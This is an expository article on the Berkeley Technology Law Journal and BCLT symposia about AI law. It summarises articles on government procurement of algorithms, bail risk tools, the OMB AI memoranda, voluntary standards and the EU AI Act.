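# The Berkeley Technology Law Journal and BCLT annual symposium and its work on artificial intelligence

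## How the symposium works, and its first issue on automated decisions

The Berkeley Technology Law Journal (BTLJ) and the Berkeley Center for Law & Technology (BCLT) hold an annual spring symposium at the University of California, Berkeley, on one question of technology law. The journal is a law review, which in the United States usually means that law students select and edit the articles. It first appeared in 1986 as the High Technology Law Journal and changed its name ten years later. BCLT is the law school's research centre for the field. Academics, practising lawyers, officials and company staff speak at the symposium, and the journal usually publishes an issue of articles from it. AI was the subject of the 23rd symposium, in April 2019, and the 28th, in February 2025. It also took up much of the 29th, in April 2026, whose theme was the Copyright Act of 1976.

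Peter Menell, a Berkeley law professor, had the idea for the centre in the early 1990s, when "tech law" meant little more than intellectual property. Shaw (2020), in *Flight Path*, writes that money was short in the early years, and that Menell and a colleague, Robert Merges, raised it from various sources with the help of Ray Ocampo, then an executive at the software company Oracle and later the centre's first executive director. By 2020 the centre had 17 faculty co-directors. Law firms now supply part of the money, and the opening pages of the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Volume 40, Issue 4* (2025) list 34 sponsors for 2024–25, all of them law firms. They sponsor the school's whole law and technology program rather than a particular symposium, but some have clients with a stake in the symposium's themes. For example, Shaw quotes a partner at one of the firms, Latham & Watkins, who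 often represents technology companies.

### From theme to panels to journal issue

The 27th symposium, held in early April 2023 and titled "From the DMCA to the DSA", shows how the organisers turn a theme into a programme. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) is the 1998 US law that shields online platforms from liability for their users' copyright infringements if they remove material on notice. The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's 2022 regulation of platforms. Rebecca Tushnet, a law professor who blogs detailed notes from conferences, covered the meeting in *27th Annual BTLJ-BCLT Symposium* (2023). Martin Senftleben of the University of Amsterdam opened with a tutorial explaining that the DSA keeps the old liability shields and adds new duties, such as disclosing the tools and algorithms that platforms use to moderate content. Irene Roche-Laguna of the European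 Commission then gave a keynote on how the DSA came about. According to Tushnet's notes, she discussed the "red lines" that its drafters managed to hold, such as the ban on forcing platforms to monitor everything their users post.

Four panels followed, each on a narrower question. The first covered how the act shifts platforms' responsibilities. In the second, Tushnet records, Jennifer Urban of Berkeley asked whether the act would have a "Brussels effect", in which firms adopt a European rule worldwide because running a separate service for Europe would cost more. She warned that the theory describes past cases and does not predict new ones. Another panel considered how the act's rules affect users' fundamental rights. A panel of industry speakers discussed operations, and Sabrina Perelman of Pinterest asked how a company could send hundreds of millions of statements a week explaining its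 moderation decisions. Over lunch, Shira Perlmutter, the head of the US Copyright Office, spoke about emerging technologies and copyright policy.

The recordings also serve as continuing education, which most American states require of lawyers. WebCredenza, a company that hosts such courses, offers individual sessions from the meeting, including the opening panel and Perlmutter's keynote.

The symposium issue tends to appear about a year after the meeting. The journal's student board includes two symposium editors. The Berkeley Technology Law Journal posted the issue from the 19th symposium, on open data and its risks to privacy and civil rights, in May 2016. Other themes include copyright reform at the 18th symposium in 2014 and the law of online platforms in 2017. Later volumes covered design patents and the Telecommunications Act of 1996.

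The 27th spring symposium was held in April 2023 and the 28th in February 2025, so there was no numbered spring edition in 2024. The same bodies held other meetings in those years with names that are easy to confuse. An autumn series on race and technology held its third edition in 2022, which covered tools such as the gunshot detector ShotSpotter and the face-recognition service Clearview AI, according to WebCredenza's *Fall 2022 BTLJ Race & Technology Symposium* (2022). In February 2023, Berkeley and New York University ran a symposium on patents and markets for technology, which also produced an issue of the journal.

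The meeting closest to this subject was a day on AI and evidence in civil litigation, held on 12 April 2024 by BCLT and the Civil Justice Research Initiative, also at Berkeley. Law360's *'Much More Is Coming'* (2024) reports that the speakers disagreed about whether a court has to understand an algorithm before it can decide who is liable for the harm it does. Nicole Ozer of the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California thought that judges did not need to understand the technology in depth. Andrew Selbst of UCLA wanted them to examine it, starting with whether the product works at all. "A surprising amount of AI on the market is broken," he said, meaning that it fails to do what its seller promises, not that it is biased. Michele Gilman, who runs a law clinic in Baltimore, said that many of her clients' disputes end up in small claims courts with limited discovery (the exchange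 of evidence before trial), so judges there never examine the algorithm. Ozer's position may suit a plaintiff who can prove harm from the outcome alone, but it helps less when the plaintiff does not know that an algorithm was involved, and Gilman said that companies do not necessarily disclose it.

### Volume 34, issue 3

The journal's first symposium issue on automated decisions is dated 2019 and went online in February 2020. The journal lists it under "Symposia" without saying there which meeting it came from. It probably came from the 23rd symposium, "Governing Machines", which was held on 4 and 5 April 2019 according to the *2019-2020 Annual Bulletin* of the Berkeley Center for Law & Technology (BCLT). One article acknowledges comments from participants in BCLT's "2019 Symposium". The articles also had other origins, as versions of at least two of the five, and apparently of a third,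 were presented at We Robot, an annual conference on the law and policy of robotics.

The Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Complete Volume 34, Issue 3* lists articles on government purchasing, bail, lawyers' software, human involvement in decisions, and hacking. All predate the general use of chatbots. The systems they discuss mostly score, sort or recognise things, and the recurring worry is that somebody has built an important choice into such a system without anyone noticing.

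*Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger 2019) begins with the case of Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced with the help of COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear his challenge. The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government there, conceded in 2017 that the use of gender in such scores raised "a serious constitutional question", but advised the justices against taking the case because it was unclear how COMPAS accounted for gender. They declined it. Mulligan and Bamberger thought the advice may have been sensible case management, but found it shocking that a challenge could reach Wisconsin's highest court, which does not allow judges to use gender as a sentencing factor, without any court being able to establish how the software used it. The state said that COMPAS compared each offender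 with a "norming" group of the same gender, but the vendor's own guide did not mention norming. Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that any official had deliberated about how the software should treat gender, and concluded that Wisconsin had left the decision to the vendor.

They have evidence that the problem extends beyond one state. Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman had sent open-records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, supplied both the algorithm and a substantial account of its development. Most of the governments had no record of what problem the model was meant to solve or how they would measure success. Some may have withheld information they had. Of sixteen courts asked about a risk assessment tool, only one gave any information, and most claimed an exemption.

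When a federal agency writes a rule, it must normally publish a proposal, take public comments and give reasons. When it buys something, it follows a different body of law, which aims for a good price, fair bidding, competition and innovation. In general, only competitors who lost the contract can challenge a purchase. The Administrative Procedure Act, the federal statute on how agencies make decisions, expressly exempts contracts from public notice and comment. The exemption makes sense for goods such as office chairs, but Mulligan and Bamberger argue that a machine-learning system is different because its design settles questions that the agency would otherwise have had to settle as policy.

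They identify five places where this happens: what the system optimises, which target variable it predicts, what kind of model it uses, what data it learns from, and how staff interact with its output. In a bail tool, for example, "risk" might mean missing a court date, a new arrest, or an arrest for a violent crime, and each definition would keep different people in jail. Tuning the tool to miss as few dangerous people as possible also means detaining more harmless ones, and somebody has to choose how many. If the system keeps learning after the agency installs it, the policy can also change without anyone making a further decision.

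Mulligan and Bamberger take their remedy from administrative law. American courts strike down agency action that is "arbitrary and capricious", a test that requires an agency to consider the factors Congress specified and give a reasoned explanation. A policy that nobody in the agency chose, or could explain, fails this test. They therefore argue that an agency should make a design choice itself, with expert knowledge and in public view, when the choice will bind its later discretion or settles a question of values. They propose getting the expertise from shared teams inside government, modeled on the US Digital Service and 18F, both from the Obama years. To involve the public, they propose impact assessments and "contestable design", meaning software that exposes the value judgments built into it and prompts staff to question and revise them while the system is in use.

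The account of the problem has held up better than the proposed remedies. The federal act does not bind the states, and COMPAS, the most striking example, comes from a state's criminal courts, where a defendant would need to rely on some other law. Comment periods and expert review also take time, and an agency has to know in advance which purchases involve policy decisions, which is hard to tell from a vendor's brochure. The institutions also proved fragile. In 2025 the Trump administration turned the Digital Service into the US DOGE Service, the home of its cost-cutting drive, and closed 18F.

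A legislature can also write the use of an algorithm into law. California did so in August 2018 with Senate Bill 10 (SB 10), which abolished money bail and replaced it in part with risk assessment tools that score people awaiting trial. *The Institutional Life of Algorithmic Risk Assessment* (Solow-Niederman, Choi and Van den Broeck, 2019) uses SB 10 to argue that asking whether a tool is fair misses part of the problem, because the statute determines who defines fairness. SB 10 called for "validated" tools that research had shown to be accurate and reliable, as if these were fixed properties of a tool. But a tool has to work in a particular county, with its own population, police and courts. The paper's We Robot summary calls the conflict between statewide principle and local fit "algorithmic federalism". This conflict has three technical consequences.

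One concerns proxies, variables that stand in for something else, as a postcode can for race even if the tool is not given data on race. How closely a postcode tracks race depends on how segregated the place is, so a statewide list of permitted variables may screen out a proxy in one county and let it through in another.

Simpson's paradox is a statistical effect in which a pattern that holds within every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined. It is easier to see with numbers, so here is an example with invented figures. Suppose a tool flags some defendants as high risk, and an auditor compares two groups of people, A and B, in two counties.

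| | Group A flagged | Group B flagged |
|---|---|---|
| North County | 2 of 20 (10%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| South County | 40 of 80 (50%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Both counties | 42 of 100 (42%) | 23 of 100 (23%) |

In each county the tool flags group B slightly more often, but across the two counties combined it flags group A nearly twice as often. This happens because most of group A lives in South County, where the tool flags about half of all people, and most of group B lives in North County, where it flags few. A state auditor would report a serious disparity against A, while each county's auditor would report a small one against B. If the state responded by lowering the scores of everyone in group A, it would widen the gap within both counties. Which comparison should count depends not only on the statistics but also on why South County's rate is so high and whether the law makes the state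 or the county responsible for fairness.

Thresholds raise the same question of authority, because someone must decide which of a tool's scores count as "high risk." A single statewide cut-off treats equal scores equally but could fill the jails in one county and hardly affect those in another. Local cut-offs can respond to local conditions, but people with the same score may then be treated differently in different counties. Solow-Niederman and colleagues ask legislators to choose deliberately who sets the cut-offs, but offer no formula. California's voters rejected SB 10 in a November 2020 referendum, by about 56% to 44%, so the law never took effect.

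Lawyers buy opaque tools as well. For their article on automated decision support and the legal profession, Daniel Kluttz and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed people who sell or use "predictive coding", software that learns from lawyers' examples which of a client's documents are relevant to a lawsuit and must go to the other side. *AI, Professionals, and Professional Work* (We Robot, 2019), which appears to be an earlier version, lists the dangers researchers have found when such systems enter a workplace: people lose skill, rely on the system too much or too little, and no longer know who is responsible. The published article adds that law firms rely on vendors and technical staff to judge whether a tool is fit for use. Kluttz and Mulligan want the profession to set up expert review of these tools, as medicine does for its own, and they too call for contestable design.

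Many proposals for controlling automation amount to keeping a "human in the loop", a person who can change the outcome. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) argues that the phrase conflates whether a person really has that power with whether a person seems to have it. Under the paper's narrow definition, a machine first sorts the cases and a human then has meaningful influence over particular ones, so the programmers who built the system do not count. If appearance and reality agree, the arrangement is either openly human, like an ordinary court, or openly automatic, like a lottery.

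Problems arise when a system appears to involve people more or less than it does. The paper uses "skeuomorphic humanity" for a machine that seems to have a person behind it, such as a fluent chatbot. "Faux automation" is the reverse, such as a delivery robot that seems to steer itself while a remote driver does the work. Both have commercial causes. Some customers dislike dealing with a machine, so a company makes it seem human, and a company that cannot yet automate a task may sell it as automated while people do the work. Someone who misreads the arrangement loses a chance to contest a decision. The public cannot debate whether it wants a field automated if it does not know whether it already is.

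Brennan-Marquez and colleagues argue that the apparent distribution of power matters as well as the real one. They cite the rule that judges must withdraw from a case even if they only appear biased, because people's faith in the courts depends on appearances too. The analogy is weaker than it looks, since a judge's apparent bias may be a sign of real bias, and a chatbot's friendly manner is not a sign of any such problem. Their point about contesting decisions does not need the analogy, and it still holds now that fluent chatbots are everywhere.

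The remaining article concerns people outside the system who try to fool it. Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, a draft for We Robot, discuss "adversarial machine learning", a set of techniques for making a model misbehave without breaking into the computer that runs it. Three of the five authors had shown that a classifier of the kind a driverless car might use could be made to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Other techniques plant blind spots in a model during training or recover private data from it afterwards. The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, centres on unauthorised access to a computer. Calo and colleagues applied the Act to a series of hypothetical cases and found it unclear whether tricking a model counts as hacking.

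If tricking counts as hacking, a traveller whose make-up defeats an airport's facial recognition might be committing a federal offence. If it does not, someone who sabotages a car's vision may escape the statute, and a company may claim good security for a product that anyone can fool. Calo was firmer in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's podcast *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2020), where he said that the act "technically" does not cover these techniques. He was more worried about the uncertainty, because it affects the outside researchers and journalists who often show that a system is biased or unsafe. His co-author David O'Hair gave the example of testing housing websites for discrimination, which requires fake user profiles that break the sites' terms of service. Calo said that Congress had had more than thirty years to revise the act. He thought it had not done so because law enforcement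 likes the act as it is, and he rejected the usual explanation that technology moves too fast for the law.

The Supreme Court narrowed the act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that a person "exceeds authorized access" only by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not by misusing information they are entitled to reach. Calo and his co-author Tadayoshi Kohno were still discussing the article's question in May 2024, at an event on AI and security research recorded in the UW Tech Policy Lab's *Is tricking a robot hacking?* (2024).

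## The 2025 symposium on AI governance and its articles on US federal policy

BTLJ and BCLT held the 28th symposium, "AI Governance at the Crossroads", on 27 and 28 February 2025, when federal AI policy was changing. President Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January. Three days later he gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sixty days to revise the rules on federal agencies' own use of AI. OMB issued the new rules on 3 April, five weeks after the symposium.

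In their *Foreword* (2025), Rehmet and Joulaee, the journal's student editors-in-chief, describe a first day of tutorials on the technology and on the main state, federal and international initiatives. Deirdre Mulligan, the Berkeley professor who co-wrote two articles in the 2019 issue, opened the second day with a keynote, and policy discussions filled the rest of the day. On the panel about federal policy, Mona Sloane took a sociological approach and described AI as "sinking deeper and deeper into the infrastructures of our everyday life". Alla Seiffert, a procurement specialist on the public policy team at Amazon Web Services, spoke last, on how federal AI directives affect companies that sell to agencies.

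The symposium issue (volume 40, issue 4) went online in spring 2026. It has a foreword and six articles, three of them on US federal policy and technical standards. The others cover the EU AI Act, judges and universities. Rehmet and Joulaee concluded from the meeting that no single sector "can, or should, shoulder this responsibility alone", and Mulligan had made much the same point in her keynote. Few would disagree, but their conclusion leaves open who decides when companies, agencies and the public want different things.

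Two of the authors had worked on the policies they discuss. Mulligan was Principal Deputy US Chief Technology Officer in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2023–24. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College, had worked in the same office. She co-wrote its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 white paper, and contributed to the OMB memorandum that her article assesses. Both disclose these posts in their author notes. Mulligan and her co-author Kenneth Bamberger are also faculty directors of BCLT.

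### Existing agencies or a new one

In *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance* (2025), Mulligan and Bamberger argue that two debates have misdirected American thinking about AI regulation. One is over whether the law should start from risks or from rights. A risk-based law imposes stricter duties on more dangerous uses, so regulators can concentrate on the worst cases, but it can leave undecided which harms count. A rights-based law sets a minimum that everyone must meet, but rights can conflict, and somebody must choose between them. Mulligan and Bamberger want to combine the two approaches, with the public deciding through its institutions which rights matter in a given field and risk assessment then serving those rights.

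The other debate is about whether AI needs its own regulator. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman endorsed an agency that would license the most capable systems. In January 2024, four senators called for a new regulator of digital markets, including AI, and cited the Food and Drug Administration as a precedent.

Mulligan and Bamberger oppose a single AI agency because AI is not an industry. The aeroplane created a new sector for the Federal Aviation Administration to oversee, whereas AI is used in hospitals, banks and schools that already have regulators. Those regulators know their fields, and Congress has already given them the power to enforce people's rights there. A single agency would also deal with a few very rich companies whose interests largely coincide, which would make it easier for them to influence the agency for their own benefit. Companies could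 also cite its general rules to avoid stricter ones in a particular field. A hospital regulator may know little about how a model works, so Mulligan and Bamberger would give the existing agencies technical help while leaving authority with them.

They find this arrangement in the Biden administration's policies. For example, the Department of Health and Human Services used an existing anti-discrimination law to issue a rule on AI in 2024. It requires healthcare providers and insurers to take "reasonable steps" to identify and reduce discrimination arising from their decision tools. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed methods of assessing risk that agencies in any field could use. Its new AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major models before and after release. A hiring drive also brought more than 200 people into government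 by the end of July 2024.

Mulligan and Bamberger also want to stop engineers from settling public questions out of public view, a concern they had already raised in "Procurement as Policy". They praise a National Telecommunications and Information Administration inquiry into AI models that let anyone download their weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour). Debate about these models had centred on weapons and cyberattacks. The agency asked for public comments, which added considerations such as research and competition. In July 2024 it concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions and that the government should keep monitoring the risks.

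They most value OMB's change to what agencies must assess. Under older rules, agencies usually assessed a computer system by itself. OMB told them to assess a "use case", meaning the system as used for a particular job, together with the staff who operate it and the people it affects. The same language model may be harmless when it summarises press releases and dangerous when it helps decide who receives a pension.

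Most of the article's evidence is about what the policies required, with little about what agencies did in response. Mulligan and Bamberger acknowledge that they cover only some of the administration's actions, and the ones they chose fit their principles well. Some of the new capacity also proved easy to cut back. The Trump administration, for example, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and narrowed its agenda.

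### The OMB memoranda

*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) supplies some of the missing evidence. Andrew Selbst, a UCLA law professor, spoke at the 2024 meeting on AI and evidence. The article compares M-24-10, the memorandum OMB issued under Biden in March 2024, with M-25-21, its replacement under Trump. Their companion memoranda on procurement are M-24-18 and M-25-22, respectively.

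The memoranda cover AI that federal agencies develop, buy or use. They exclude some uses outside an agency's core work, such as systems used only for research. A separate memorandum of October 2024 set similar requirements for national security systems. The definition of AI is deliberately broad and includes simple statistical models such as logistic regression, which the Department of Veterans Affairs uses to score patients' health risks. A narrower definition would let an agency avoid the rules by choosing a cruder tool, even though a crude formula can cause someone to lose their benefits as a neural network can.

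The strictest duties apply only to systems with significant effects on people or important infrastructure. The Biden memorandum sorted these into "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, and the Trump memorandum merges the two into "high-impact" AI. Both list uses that agencies must presume fall into these categories, including law enforcement risk assessments and systems that control access to benefits. The Trump list omits election infrastructure and various educational uses, such as detecting cheating, that were on the Biden list.

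An agency must test a high-impact system and write an impact assessment before using it. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who operate it and offer people a way to appeal. An agency that cannot meet these minimum practices must stop using the system. Every agency appoints a Chief AI Officer, who can waive a requirement for a particular system if the officer finds in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. Agencies must also publish an inventory of their AI uses.

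### Buying a tool to screen benefit claims

Suppose an agency wants to buy a program that scores disability claims for signs of fraud and sends high-scoring claims to a slower manual check. The rules apply even though a private company built the program, and even if it is only a regression model. The agency will probably have to treat the program as high-impact because it affects access to benefits. Officials might reply that the program only sorts the queue and that a person makes every decision. That argument had some force under the Biden memorandum, because the stricter duties applied only where the system's output was "a principal basis" for a decision.

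The contract must then require compliance with the minimum practices. Before switching the program on, the agency must document its purpose and expected benefit and compare it with the existing process. That should prompt officials to ask how many frauds their staff already catch and how many honest claimants the program would delay. The agency must also test the program. Under the Biden memorandum, agencies were to test from outside if the vendor would not reveal its code or data, for instance by submitting sample claims and examining the scores. Test conditions were to be as close as possible to actual use, so a vendor's demonstration on tidy records would not be enough.

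If the program does badly in the tests, the agency must fix the problem, obtain a waiver or do without the program. Up to this point the two memoranda have much the same requirements, though the Trump version is less detailed. Their requirements differ more once the program has flagged an honest claimant.

| | Biden memorandum | Trump memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the claimant about an adverse decision | Required | No longer required |
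| Letting the claimant choose a human process instead | Required where practicable | No longer required |
| Offering an appeal | Required where practicable | Still required |
| Dealing with unequal effects on groups | Agency must reduce unlawful discrimination, harmful bias and losses of equity | Agency must look, where feasible, for harms that may break civil rights or privacy law, and apply "appropriate mitigations" |

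The loss of the notice requirement weakens the right to appeal, because a claimant who waits four months for a payment may blame an overworked office and never learn that a score caused the delay.

The change on unequal effects may matter even more. If the program flags claimants from one ethnic group twice as often as others, lawyers call this disparate impact, even if nobody intended it. A 2025 executive order declared that the doctrine of disparate impact "violates our Constitution", but Friedler and Selbst say this misstates current law. They also point out that algorithms discriminate this way more often than through deliberate unequal treatment. An agency that follows the administration's view could find such a disparity in its tests and conclude that it doesn't need to correct it.

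### How agencies complied

The inventories that agencies filed after the 2024 election show how much depends on the agency. Friedler and Selbst report that Veterans Affairs listed 229 uses of AI, 145 of them affecting rights or safety, and obtained extensions for almost all of these. The department wrote thoughtful evaluations of the systems it did assess. In its entry on REACH VET, a model that predicts veterans' risk of suicide, it warned that clinicians might rely on the model too much and admitted that the model's performance was getting worse.

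The Department of Justice listed 240 AI uses, 140 of them affecting rights or safety, and took no extensions. For every working system it had to assess, it listed the key risks as "None". These systems included biometric tools and ShotSpotter, even though a study the department had funded pointed to risks in gunshot detection.

The government-wide totals are less clear. In Brookings' *Five points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI*, Friedler and Selbst put the 2024 inventory at over 1,700 uses, 227 of them high-impact. Their symposium article gives a total of more than 2,000, with 285 uses affecting rights or safety at Veterans Affairs and Justice alone. The totals probably come from different versions of the inventory.

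The Justice entries suggest a weakness in the design, because an agency can complete the form without thinking about the risks. OMB lacks the staff and specialist knowledge to check thousands of systems, so it asks agencies to follow procedures and largely trusts them to judge the results. Friedler and Selbst accept that this approach leads to uneven compliance and works only if each administration enforces its own rules and outsiders keep up the pressure.

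Canadian departments instead answer a questionnaire that produces a risk score, and higher scores bring stricter procedures and more senior approval. Officials have less room to give an answer like "None" because they must choose from set options. But they can lower the score by listing mitigations, so a strength in one area may offset a danger in another. Agencies cannot make that trade under the American memoranda, because they must meet every minimum practice that has not been waived. Friedler and Selbst decline to say which method is better. They call both "intermediate instruments", rules that turn broad principles into tasks an agency can carry out.

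Friedler and Selbst were surprised by how much survived the change of president. The Trump memorandum is about a third shorter and drops the words "equity" and "bias", but it keeps the definition of AI, the Chief AI Officers, the inventories and the duty to stop using systems that fall short. They think any large government needs a document of this kind, and they also cite staff continuity and the work of starting again as reasons. Two statutes, from 2020 and 2022, require OMB to issue such guidance, so an administration can rewrite it but cannot easily abandon it.

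M-25-21 gave agencies until April 2026 to document that their high-impact systems met the minimum practices. In December 2025 OMB issued another memorandum, M-26-04, which requires agencies buying large language models to seek ones that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The law firm Epstein Becker & Green recommended the 2025 memoranda to private companies as useful guidance in *New Federal Agency Policies and Protocols for Artificial Intelligence Utilization and Procurement*.

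### Leaving the rules to standards bodies

In *Taking Standards Seriously* (2025), Alexander Mueller and Christopher Yoo of the University of Pennsylvania argue that private bodies should have the main role in AI governance, through voluntary technical standards like the one that lets a laptop connect to any Wi-Fi network. Committees of engineers and companies, often joined by academics and civil society groups, write such standards by consensus. Some standards cover the technology itself, and others cover how an organisation manages it. For AI, Mueller and Yoo want standard tests for robustness and bias, a common format for disclosing a model's training data and limitations, and an agreed way to report flaws.

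Mueller and Yoo think standards are imperfect but should be compared with government regulation as each works in practice. They borrow from the economist Harold Demsetz the "nirvana" fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a real institution because it falls short of an imaginary one. They think standards do better than regulation because standards let rival approaches compete, draw on people close to the technology, change quickly and cross borders easily. They concede that standards do not bind anyone and that industry may capture the process, but believe careful design and government support can make these problems manageable.

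Their evidence comes from earlier digital technologies. Many people expected Bluetooth to become the usual way to connect devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi won because it had better range and speed. Tim Berners-Lee and other web pioneers left the Internet Engineering Task Force because they were frustrated by its slowness, and founded the World Wide Web Consortium. By contrast, the US government's Clipper Chip of the 1990s, which would have given the police access to encrypted communications, failed within a few years, partly because a researcher found serious flaws in it.

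The Wi-Fi example does not carry over well to the disability tool. People who bought a poor wireless device noticed and chose another. The disability program's customer is the agency, not the honest claimants it flags, and the agency may be content with a program that delays too many claims if that saves money. Competition between standards would then reward whatever suits agencies and vendors. The history of the web raises a similar worry, because companies that can leave a committee for being slow can also leave if its rules are strict.

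Mueller and Yoo also compare standards mainly with traditional regulation, which prescribes exactly what companies must do. Mulligan and Bamberger do not defend such regulation either, and say at the start of their article that AI is not suited to it. The OMB memoranda set out what agencies must examine but leave the method to them, so a good private standard for testing could help an agency comply. Mueller and Yoo disagree with Mulligan and Bamberger mainly over questions of value, such as which kinds of error matter most and how many are acceptable.

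Mulligan and Bamberger's argument is strong because a test for bias has to define bias, and reasonable definitions can conflict. *Can AI Standards Have Politics?* uses examples from the European Union, China and the United States to argue that standards are neither objective nor neutral. Mueller and Yoo partly agree, and reply that a well-run standards committee can be a place to negotiate what fairness should mean. But large companies can pay people to attend such committees for years, and disability claimants cannot. An agency at least answers to Congress and the courts and has a legal duty to the people it serves.

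Mueller and Yoo's best reply is that agencies often lack the knowledge to use their authority well. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* reports that lawyers and engineers working on AI rules use such different vocabularies that regulators struggle to challenge companies' self-assessments. The expertise that Mulligan and Bamberger admired also depended on who was president, whereas an election does not change who controls a private standards body. The growing number of companies involved in a single AI product strengthens the case for common specifications. In *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (2026), Yoo describes AI as increasingly built by several parties, each supplying one layer.

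Companies' own assessments are hard to check, and voluntary standards have the same problem, since somebody has to verify that a company follows the standard it has adopted. Public rules can also outlast an election, as the survival of the OMB memoranda shows. It would be more workable for standards bodies to choose the methods of measurement and for agencies to decide how much harm is acceptable, provided that the agencies have enough technical staff to interpret the measurements.

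The federal government has relied on voluntary promises from AI companies under both Biden and Trump. Mulligan and Bamberger list the commitments that seven AI companies made in July 2023, which included security testing before release, among the Biden administration's achievements. On 3 December 2026, the Trump White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

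## The 2025 issue on European law, judges and universities

Mulligan and Bamberger want American agencies to regulate AI field by field. The European Union instead passed the AI Act, a single regulation for AI in every field, which entered into force in August 2024. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2025) explains the law to American lawyers. Margot Kaminski teaches at Colorado Law School, and Andrew Selbst also co-wrote the issue's article on the OMB memoranda.

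The first article of the AI Act names the "uptake" of trustworthy AI as a purpose, alongside the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. Kaminski and Selbst say that Americans misread the Act because they often assume that European regulators follow the precautionary principle and hold back new technology until they are sure of it. A single set of rules lets a company sell the same system in all 27 member states. The law bans a few practices outright, but the rest of it rests on the assumption that AI will come into use and that its makers can fix its faults.

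The core of the AI Act comes from EU product safety law, which also covers toys and lifts. Under that law, a manufacturer carries out a "conformity assessment" to show that a product meets the essential requirements, puts a CE mark on it and can then sell it throughout the EU. National market surveillance authorities monitor products already on sale and can order a recall. The Act applies this scheme mainly to "providers", who develop AI systems, and "deployers", who use them.

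Kaminski and Selbst compare the Act's risk classes to a traffic light. Red covers banned practices such as social scoring and scraping people's photographs to build a face-recognition system. Police also may not identify people by their faces in public in real time, with exceptions that generally need advance approval from a judge or an independent authority. Yellow covers high-risk systems. These either are part of a product that already has its own safety law, such as a medical device, or belong to one of eight listed areas, including education, employment, public benefits and policing. Green covers everything else, though some disclosure duties still apply. Chatbot users, for example, must be told that they are dealing with AI.

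### Software that ranks job applicants

Suppose an American company sells software that ranks job applicants, and a private employer in France uses it. The company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The Act applies to the company because it sells the system in the EU.

Ranking applicants is not itself banned, but the software could break the ban on emotion recognition at work if it also inferred applicants' emotions from video interviews.

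Recruitment is on the high-risk list. A provider can opt out of that category if its system plays only a minor part in a human decision. No authority reviews that judgement before the system goes on sale, and the provider only has to document its reasoning and register the system. Kaminski and Selbst point out that this gives companies a reason to add a person to the process "whether authentically or performatively", which is the confusion that Brennan-Marquez and colleagues described in 2019. But a system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. The ranking software evaluates applicants from their personal data, so the company would struggle to opt out. A program that only converts CVs into a common format would probably qualify for the exemption.

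The company must then set up a process for finding and reducing risks, test the software, write technical documentation and make the software log its own operation. The training data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and statistically suited to the people the software will rank. A model trained on applications to American technology firms might therefore need new data before a French hospital could use it. COMPAS had a similar weakness, because nobody had validated it on Wisconsin's population when Loomis challenged his sentence. The company may process sensitive data such as race to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and the company follows certain safeguards.

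Next, the company certifies its own compliance, which the Act allows for almost all the listed uses. Only biometric systems that do not follow published standards need an outside assessor. AI in physical products goes through the checks required by the law on those products, which Kaminski and Selbst describe as third-party assessment. European critics see this difference as proof that the law gives fundamental rights less weight than physical safety. The criticism is convincing for hiring software, because its failures are harder to notice than a lift breaking down. A rejected applicant cannot see how the software ranked everyone else.

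The employer has fewer duties. It must follow the company's instructions, use suitable input data, keep the logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. It must also give competent staff the authority to oversee the system, but the company's manual determines how much oversight is required. If the manual only requires a recruiter to approve each shortlist, the employer can comply without anyone examining the rankings. A private employer does not usually have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using the software. That duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance.

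The employer must tell workers and their representatives before using the software in the workplace, and must tell applicants that a high-risk system played a part in the decision. Applicants can also ask for an explanation. They are better off in this respect than benefit claimants in the United States, because the Trump memorandum no longer requires agencies to tell people about adverse decisions.

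An applicant who suspects discrimination can complain to the market surveillance authority but cannot sue under the Act. To sue, they would need to rely on data protection or equality law. The authority can demand the company's documents and data, and order it to correct or withdraw the software. A company that breaches the main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its annual revenue, whichever is higher. For breaking the bans, the limits are €35 million and 7%.

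Each country chooses its own authority, so the same complaint could reach very different officials. Finland gave its transport and communications agency a central role, Italy proposed its cybersecurity agency, and Luxembourg and Malta turned to their data protection authorities. Kaminski and Selbst worry that officials trained in product safety will know little about fundamental rights. They rely on the text of the law and the national plans, because the authorities had hardly begun to enforce the law.

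The Act's rules take effect in stages under Article 113. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing some of them, in a package called the Digital Omnibus.

| Rules | Start date in the 2024 Act | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | 2 February 2025 | No change |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Extra time for some existing systems to mark their output |
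| Listed high-risk uses, including hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 at the latest |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 at the latest |

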